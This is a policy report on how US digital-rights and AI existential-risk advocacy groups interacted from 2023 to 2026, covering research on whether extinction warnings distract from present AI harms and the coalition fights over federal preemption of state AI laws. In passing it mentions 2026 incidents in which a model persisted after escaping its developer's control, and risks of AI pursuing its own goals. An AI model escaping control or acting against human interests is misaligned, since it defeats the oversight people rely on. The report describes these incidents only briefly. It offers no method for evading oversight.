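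Greer wanted Congress to pass strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm. She asked lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. She also said unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", whether people used it to kill each other or swarms of AI agents did the damage.

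Greer's statement weakens two of the proposed causes. She is a prominent digital-rights campaigner and accepted that AI agents could do immense harm, so disbelief in the danger is not inherent to digital-rights work. She also treated prevention as urgent without waiting for a larger disaster, which suggests that standards of evidence are less of an obstacle than they were. She distrusted the companies as much as ever, but she directed that distrust at their executives and did not criticise any existential-risk group.

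The statement is limited evidence of a wider change. It came from one organisation, and without a comparable earlier statement it is impossible to know how far the summer's events changed Greer's mind. EFF was noticeably more sceptical four days later. Fight for the Future also didn't sign the September 16 letter to the Senate, even though it agreed with the signatories about the danger and its demand for binding regulation closely matched theirs. It may not have received an invitation.

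Suspicion of the companies extended beyond digital-rights groups and the left. The Week quotes the conservative magazine National Review as "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", because Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched their companies.

On September 29, the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, which gave the sceptics more support. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The agreement fell short of both Greer's demands and the mandatory government standards that the existential-risk groups had requested two weeks earlier.

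### What more contact could change

Contact is most likely to help correct mistaken assumptions about what each group stands for. An existential-risk group could show a digital-rights group its donor list and the bills on which it had opposed AI companies. A digital-rights group could explain that it objects to who receives the records under a reporting rule and does not oppose safety testing. Contact could also improve some of the vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues note that using "safety" only for extinction implies that a person facing biased policing has no safety problem.

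Personal hostility may also ease once people have worked together. Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on a point or criticise their own side. Greer's statement worked somewhat like this, because a campaigner with no stake in the AI companies' success endorsed part of their warning.

Disagreements about evidence are harder to resolve, but joint work could narrow them. Bristow and colleagues suggest that opponents identify the assumptions that divide them and test the ones they can. The 2026 incidents would be a good subject. Researchers from both sides could examine the same records and estimate how much of each incident resulted from weak security and how much from the model's persistence after it escaped. They would probably still disagree about what future models will do.

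The two groups would still have different priorities if they met more often. If a senator has time for one amendment, an organisation that prioritises people already suffering discrimination may choose a different amendment from one that prioritises preventing extinction, even if they understand each other perfectly. EFF is also cautious about government power because it has spent decades suing the government, and an existential-risk group is unlikely to persuade it to be less cautious.

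Open models may be the clearest case. Greer wants regulation that does not undermine them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, considers open-weight frontier models unsafe and thinks nothing can fix that. He argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what officials decide. The two sides could compromise by restricting only models above some threshold, but they would still disagree about whether to publish the weights of a model above it.

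## Does warning about extinction draw attention from present harms?

The distraction claim is that warnings about extinction take attention or resources from harms AI already causes. Critics made it in response to the 2023 open letters, and EFF repeated it in objecting to SB 1047. If it is true, digital-rights groups have a good reason to keep their distance from existential-risk groups. Researchers have directly tested the claim only as it applies to the public's worries, and the results mostly went against it. The evidence on news coverage, money and legislators' time is indirect.

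### What the claim says

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the argument out in premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

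Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT better explains the rise in investment, and they note that executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. They concede that some tradeoffs are possible. Uuk, a coauthor, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Other academics still defend the argument, including Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who argued in *AI going rogue?* (2025) that speculation about extinction hinders regulation of AI's present harms.

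Some critics also accuse companies of wanting to distract people. That is a separate question from whether warnings about extinction actually distract them, because a company could try to distract regulators and fail, and a sincere warning could distract them by accident.

Whether warnings about extinction draw attention from present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose that articles about biased algorithms rose from 100 a month to 150 after the 2023 letters. If there would have been 180 without the letters, then the letters distracted journalists even though coverage grew, but if there would have been only 120, the letters increased coverage. Most of the evidence consists of totals or trends, which cannot distinguish between these cases.

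The claim has at least four versions, and some could be true while others are false:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- News coverage: stories about extinction replace stories about present harms.
- Money: funders give less to work on present harms because they are paying for work on extinction.
- Legislators' time: officials do less about present harms because they are busy with extinction.

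### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first version in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

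Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines warned of catastrophe, another's covered immediate harms, and the third's described AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups read about different subjects in similar prose.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

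The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The adjusted values account for the large number of comparisons, since the studies together had 69 preregistered hypotheses.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
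| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

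The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but concern about immediate harms, which was higher to begin with, mostly stayed the same or rose. In the third study, people rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally on impact.

The exception is the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, just short of significance after adjustment. The larger third study did not repeat this result. Judging by its unadjusted P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. The second study's drop was larger, so chance may not fully explain it. Unlike the third, the second study included British participants and had each person rate only one statement of each kind. Either difference could have affected the result.

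The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. The text reports no consistent evidence of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstated the opposite result when it concluded that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms. Only the first study's increase was significant after adjustment.

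The same post claims the reverse, that AI ethics has hurt the case for preventing extinction by making the word "safety" unacceptable to the Trump administration. It offers no measurements. Hoes and Gilardi's data could partly test this claim, but the regressions in their article cover only the catastrophe headlines.

An experiment with five headlines cannot reproduce months of news. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so comparing the groups would not reveal any change it had already made to what people worried about. Participants can also rate two problems 9 out of 10 without choosing between them, while a committee has to divide limited time among bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

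Extinction warnings may also be too weak to crowd out much public concern about present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people worry more about AI when they hear about closer harms such as lost jobs.

### Searches and followers

Online searches are another measure of public interest. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side. Grunewald found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. Several prominent critics of AI companies also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster after the warnings.

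Grunewald then estimated how searches for each topic changed with searches for existential risk, after accounting for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by about 0.1.

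The two falls fit the distraction claim but are weak evidence for it. The estimates assume that nothing besides general interest in AI affected both sets of searches, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. "Copyright" also covers far more than AI. The follower counts are a poor measure of attention to bias, because a critic can attract followers by arguing about extinction.

### News coverage

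Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Among the larger regions, the share mentioning existential risks ranged from 6.7% in North America to 9.0% in Europe. Privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) each appeared nearly twice as often as existential risks.

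These figures are approximate. The sample left out articles behind paywalls, and a manual check found that the model had put about 15% of the effects in a clearly wrong category. Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story.

Still, extinction clearly did not take over the news. The published figures combine almost three years of coverage, though, so they do not show whether stories about discrimination became less common when FLI and CAIS published their statements. Monthly counts from the same articles could help to answer this, since the collection starts more than a year before the first letter.

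*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) tracked changes over time in Swedish opinion pieces and other argumentative texts. The emphasis on short-term risks increased after ChatGPT appeared, and long-term risks did not feature much. This is reassuring about Sweden, but it is weak evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people, because there was little such talk there.

### Money

Grunewald found no sign of a funding squeeze in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three in its previous grant, also in 2021. Both organisations therefore got more per year than before.

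Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have planned these grants before the spring letters. Humanity AI's funding commitment is better evidence because it came more than two years after the letters.

Neither example shows what funders would have given if nobody had warned about extinction. The two groups mostly have different funders, so money that went to existential-risk work might not otherwise have gone to digital rights. Researchers could test this directly by finding funders that moved money from one cause to the other and asking them why, but no known study has done so.

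### Legislators' time

Advocacy groups probably have the most to lose from competition for legislators' time, and early evidence of such competition was mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order followed months of extinction warnings, but it also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, put more emphasis on existential risk. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to it, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

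Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by comparing it to climate summits, which naturally prioritize global warming over local problems such as air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because disinformation and surveillance technology also cross borders.

They also cite California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed bills on deepfakes. These decisions show what he would accept, but not how much time legislators and their staff spent on SB 1047 or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

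Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They analysed 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had scored how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. The table shows ten of these risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
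|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
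| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Discrimination comes up more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to loss of control. But existential-risk groups also worry about dangerous capabilities, which come up more often than discrimination, so the comparison depends on which risks count as those groups' concerns.

Some present harms, such as inequality, get very little attention. Hung and colleagues suggest this may be because people find it hard to agree on questions of distribution, a difficulty that would exist even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

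Counting documents doesn't measure the time spent on an issue, and the count can include bills that never got a hearing. The totals also include three years before the 2023 letters and don't show a trend. MIT, whose project produced the scores, warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use governance language.

State legislatures have passed laws about present harms and frontier models at the same time. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than in any other category of AI legislation. At least a dozen became law. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, legislators increased their scrutiny of frontier models while favouring bills on specific subjects, such as chatbots and algorithmic pricing, over broad AI laws. Chatbot bills might therefore be taking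 more of legislators' time away from a general law against algorithmic discrimination than warnings about extinction are.

Warnings about extinction are more likely to displace present harms where space is limited, such as on a list of risks that companies must assess or a panel of witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Each executive took a seat that could have gone to someone harmed by an algorithm. But senators might well have invited the same executives even if nobody had mentioned extinction, since companies like theirs build the technology.

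Parliamentary records could show whether discussion of extinction takes time from discussion of present harms, but researchers would need to look at all debates about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers 33 parliaments but only what their members said about AI and work, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Arvind Narayanan, whose phishing example EFF used against SB 1047, admitted in a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that he had been wrong about the distraction claim. He said that neither public opinion nor the work of advocacy coalitions had supported it. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Narayanan knows the policy debate well and had no obvious reason to favour this conclusion. However, policies that helped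 both sides are easier to find than proposals on present harms that never got a hearing.

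## What happened when both opposed a ban on state AI laws?

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, and failed both times. Digital-rights groups and several existential-risk groups, broadly defined, opposed both attempts, often by signing the same letters. Governors, attorneys general and some Republicans also objected, so the groups were not solely responsible for the outcome. New proposals in 2026 were a harder test for the coalition because they offered some members a benefit in exchange for giving up state laws that other members wanted to keep.

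### The ten-year moratorium

On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have applied to both hiring software and chatbots.

Both groups stood to lose from the ban. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Tech Policy Press that it seemed to be largely a reaction to SB 1047 and to state bills on bias in hiring, housing and lending. The ban offered neither group any federal protection in return.

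On May 19, Demand Progress and about 140 other organisations urged the House to reject the clause. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists Access Now, CDT, EPIC, Fight for the Future, Mozilla and Public Knowledge among the signatories, along with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder Timnit Gebru had sharply criticised the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, also signed.

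The text was mostly about discrimination, children, health care and deepfakes. Cyberattacks and biological weapons came up once, at the end of a list of possible abuses. The signatories said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but were united on this one.

Encode also helped lead a second letter that week. Common Sense Media (2025) announced on May 21 that it had worked with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance to organise the letter, which 77 groups backed. The groups argued mainly from the dangers AI poses to children, but also mentioned whistleblower protections, which existential-risk groups want for other reasons. Three of the four organisers had also signed the May 19 letter.

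ARI, Public Citizen and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, ran a joint petition drive. They had to share a website and a publicity campaign, which took more cooperation than signing a letter. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* reports that the drive gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks. ARI's president, Brad Carson, defended transparency rules and protections for young people and artists. Accountable Tech called the moratorium a gift to Big Tech, Public Citizen praised the work of state legislators, and none of the three groups mentioned extinction.

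EFF opposed the moratorium independently. It said in a statement that it supported some state AI bills and opposed others, but that stopping states from acting at all would favour companies. It had long made the same argument about federal laws that override stronger state privacy laws. EFF had objected to much of SB 1047 a year earlier, so it was defending the states' power to pass laws it might not like.

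The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led more than 50 civil-rights organisations in sending a separate letter. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* reports that the groups cited laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia requiring tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition. They warned that without those laws, police could make false arrests using untested technology. The Leadership Conference had already signed the May 19 letter, so writing separately didn't mean it rejected the larger coalition.

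### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with the moratorium still in it. According to IAPP, the final version added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. One more vote against the bill would have defeated it, but few Republicans were likely to vote down their party's whole budget over AI.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had to fit the moratorium into reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. He therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, explains in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Cruz's revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband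 programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would add.

The Demand Progress coalition wrote to the Senate on June 25. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) called the funding condition "budgetary blackmail" and said no version of the moratorium would be acceptable. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year compromise with Cruz but soon turned against it, saying it could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

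The vote makes opposition look stronger than it was. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once the compromise collapsed. The Center for American Progress concluded that the moratorium failed because of bad drafting and procedural problems rather than because almost every senator opposed the idea. This conclusion is credible because the center's advocacy arm had signed the June letter and could have claimed a popular victory.

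Drafting was not the only factor. Blackburn also objected to how the moratorium would affect children and artists. She was open to preemption, but said Congress should first pass federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had co-written.

### The defence bill and the executive order

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering a ban on state AI laws in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) followed two days later, with about 250 signatories. The organisers moved quickly partly because they reused much of the May letter.

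New signatories included the AI Now Institute, Common Cause and the Alliance for Secure AI. ARI was not on the list but published a letter from state legislators. MacKenzie reports in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* that the legislators came from both parties. EFF again wrote alone, and said it would have the same concerns if the ban appeared in a separate bill or an executive order.

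The table shows who signed the main coalition letters. The last column is a June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act.

| Organisation | House, May 2025 | Senate, June 2025 | Defence bill, November 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now, Fight for the Future | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CDT, EPIC, Mozilla, Public Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EFF, ACLU | No | No | No | No |
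| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, CAIS Action Fund | No | No | No | No |

On the strictest definition, no existential-risk group signed any of these letters, though the Future of Life Institute did sign the February 2026 letter against preemption. However, Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, signed three letters with CDT and EPIC, so the best-known digital-rights groups were evidently willing to sign alongside at least some organisations that lobby on catastrophic risk. Neither CDT nor EPIC signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate.

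On December 2, Scalise gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill. Other Republicans had opposed putting it there, according to Belanger's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025). Whistleblower groups sent Congress their own letter the same day, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The letter probably came too late to make a difference.

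President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal those laws, but it made some federal broadband money off limits to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

The White House could also lobby state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate, even though opponents of preemption had defeated it in Congress.

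In March the White House again asked Congress for a single national standard. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called this a handout to Big Tech at the expense of "our kids, our communities, and our jobs". The institute was founded to prevent large-scale catastrophe, but by then it was using much the same arguments as Public Citizen.

### What the Great American AI Act offered each group

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, was a more tempting offer than the moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with nothing. The draft combined a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models with federal rules for the largest developers. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI.

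Under the draft bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $300 million over three years. The audits and the ban on state laws would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

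The state laws at risk included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also displace part of a California law on watermarking AI content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

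The effect on each group depended on how courts interpreted "development". The table lists each group's likely gains and losses, inferred from the draft's provisions and the groups' priorities.

| | Digital-rights groups | Existential-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Some public disclosure; protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Regular audits, published safety plans, large penalties and a better-funded federal agency |
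| Losses if courts read "development" narrowly | California's rules on training data and watermarks | States' power to require testing before release or to strengthen their frontier laws |
| Further losses if courts read it broadly | State laws on biased algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots | Few |

An existential-risk group that cared only about frontier safety could therefore have seen the draft as a reasonable trade of some state powers for a national audit requirement, something California had dropped from SB 53. Digital-rights groups would have gained much less, and could have lost many of the state laws they valued most if a court ruled against them.

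Critics expected companies to push for the broad reading. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argued that the line between development and use "falls apart" because developers make a model safe mainly by training it. By this reasoning, a state that forbids an algorithm to deny loans on the basis of race also regulates how developers build it. Among other evidence, the paper cited the libertarian Cato Institute for the complaint that a California bill on children's chatbots would force companies to change how they train their models.

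This argument overstates the problem in some cases. A state can punish a lender for discriminating without telling anyone how to train a model, and the lender can comply by using a different model. Saxena (2026) also notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft left general privacy, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in place.

The signatories were more convincing about the cost of litigation. A company could spend years arguing that a state law was really about AI development, and an attorney general with a small budget might decide not to sue. In a separate letter, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, made the same prediction. Neither group could prove how courts would rule, but a state might drop a case long before a ruling.

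### The groups refused the trade

ARI began advertising against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, the week the draft was released. Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI found the draft more tempting. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and told the Washington Examiner that not using independent auditors would be riskier than using them.

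But Steinhauser opposed the preemption clause. He told Roll Call that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. These were mainly other groups' causes, yet he cited them as a reason to reject a bill that offered his own organisation much of what it wanted. Two weeks later the Alliance signed Demand Progress' letter with Access Now and Fight for the Future.

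Public Citizen objected to the draft's preemption and its omissions. According to CNA, the group said the draft left out discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, AI companions, deepfakes and growing market concentration. Two union leaders gave the draft a "hard no", and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a non-starter. The Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, praised the draft, while NetChoice, another trade group, complained that the audits could expose trade secrets.

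Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists a smaller coalition than the one that opposed the defence bill. CDT, EPIC, Mozilla, Public Knowledge and Encode had all signed in November but did not sign this time. Their absence does not necessarily mean they approved of the draft. EPIC fought preemption separately throughout 2026, and the ACLU, which had signed none of the letters, issued its own warning about the draft.

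Existential-risk groups also had a self-interested reason to refuse. They had recently won state frontier safety laws, while Congress had passed none. The federal audits would expire after three years, giving developers another chance to lobby against them. A sensible preference for existing laws may have mattered more than loyalty to coalition partners.

### A deal over children's safety

Meanwhile, Blackburn and the White House were discussing a different deal. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that the deal would have combined preemption with some or all of three bills: the Kids Online Safety Act, the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to do more to check users' ages, and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas. White House officials met children's safety groups to discuss the first two.

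Blackburn had already included two of the bills in her own draft in March, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The ban under discussion in June was narrower than the 2025 moratorium because it would have overridden state AI laws only on subjects the federal package covered.

This proposal threatened the coalition in a different way, by offering child-safety groups, which had helped defeat the moratorium, a chance to win federal laws that some of them had wanted for years. Digital-rights groups could have lost on two issues, because the package would have overridden some state AI laws and encouraged the age checks that EFF and CDT oppose. Existential-risk groups would have gained little, since none of the three bills deals with frontier models.

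There is no evidence that the child-safety groups in the 2025 coalition accepted the offer. Common Sense Media signed the June 18 letter against the Great American AI Act, but that was a separate bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which supports preemption, also disliked the package. It thought tying preemption to bills Congress was still debating could sabotage all of them.

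### The Frontier Act and Anthropic's leaked bill

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. They put the safety rules in the separate Frontier Act, which they introduced on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the Frontier Act would bar states from placing new obligations on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules protecting minors would stay in force.

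Under the narrower clause, existential-risk groups now had the most to lose. A state law against biased hiring software was fairly safe from preemption, but a stronger version of SB 53 was not. Digital-rights groups could have decided that preemption was no longer their problem and left the existential-risk groups to fight it alone.

Anthropic's proposal carried the same risk. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

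In return, the federal government would have gained a limited power to block dangerous models. The danger had to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model.

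Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

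The evaluators would also not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing it. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as explaining that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker shutdown powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

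EFF had raised much the same worry about government power after the administration's actions against Anthropic. The draft required officials to convince a judge before they could block a model, which is a familiar civil-liberties safeguard. It also protected civil-rights laws, so a digital-rights group might have found it tolerable. Encode considered the court process one of the draft's worst features because it wants the government to be able to act quickly.

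Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted the wording to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

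Encode and other safety advocates led the public criticism of the bill, even though it came from the company with the closest ties to their movement. The leak therefore doesn't clearly confirm the fear that safety-minded companies and existential-risk groups are on the same side.

### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised Frontier Act that would set a federal minimum and allow stronger state laws.

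By early December, the Frontier Act had two serious rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's Monitor Act would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

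None of the bills had become law. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's new version, and Trump could still veto anything the new Congress passed. Preserving state laws had made the bills better for the coalition, but it may also have made Republican votes harder to win.

### How much did the coalition achieve?

The people who defeated the moratorium had to persuade Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025. The Demand Progress letters were not ideal for this because their signatories included unions, Greenpeace and, by November, the Green Party of Ohio. Republican senators had more reason to listen to their own governors, or to the 40 attorneys general who objected in May 2025. Kelley Drye & Warren reports that another bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed the second attempt.

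A Punchbowl News report reproduced in The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) says that states' rights Republicans and social conservatives joined Democrats to defeat the moratorium. It also warned that preemption would be hard to add to the defence bill because party leaders didn't want to lose votes for the whole package. That concern explains much of the second defeat, apart from anything advocacy groups did.

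The best evidence for the coalition's influence is Blackburn's change of mind, because her stated reasons closely matched those in the child-safety letter Encode had helped organise. But she may have reached the same decision without reading the letter, since she had worked on children's safety for years and the moratorium could have weakened a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations.

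It is even less clear that cooperation between digital-rights and existential-risk groups made a difference. Without Encode and ARI, the May 2025 letter would still have had about 140 signatories. Encode probably contributed more by working with parents' groups than by signing, and ARI by running its petition and publicising state legislators' objections. EFF wanted the same result but made its case alone.

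The groups may have had more influence in 2026, when some of them could offer or withhold an endorsement. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI refused to endorse the Great American AI Act, so its sponsors could not use their support to tell undecided Democrats that safety advocates accepted preemption. Trahan's later change of position fits this explanation, but it also came after a summer of AI incidents and an election her party won.

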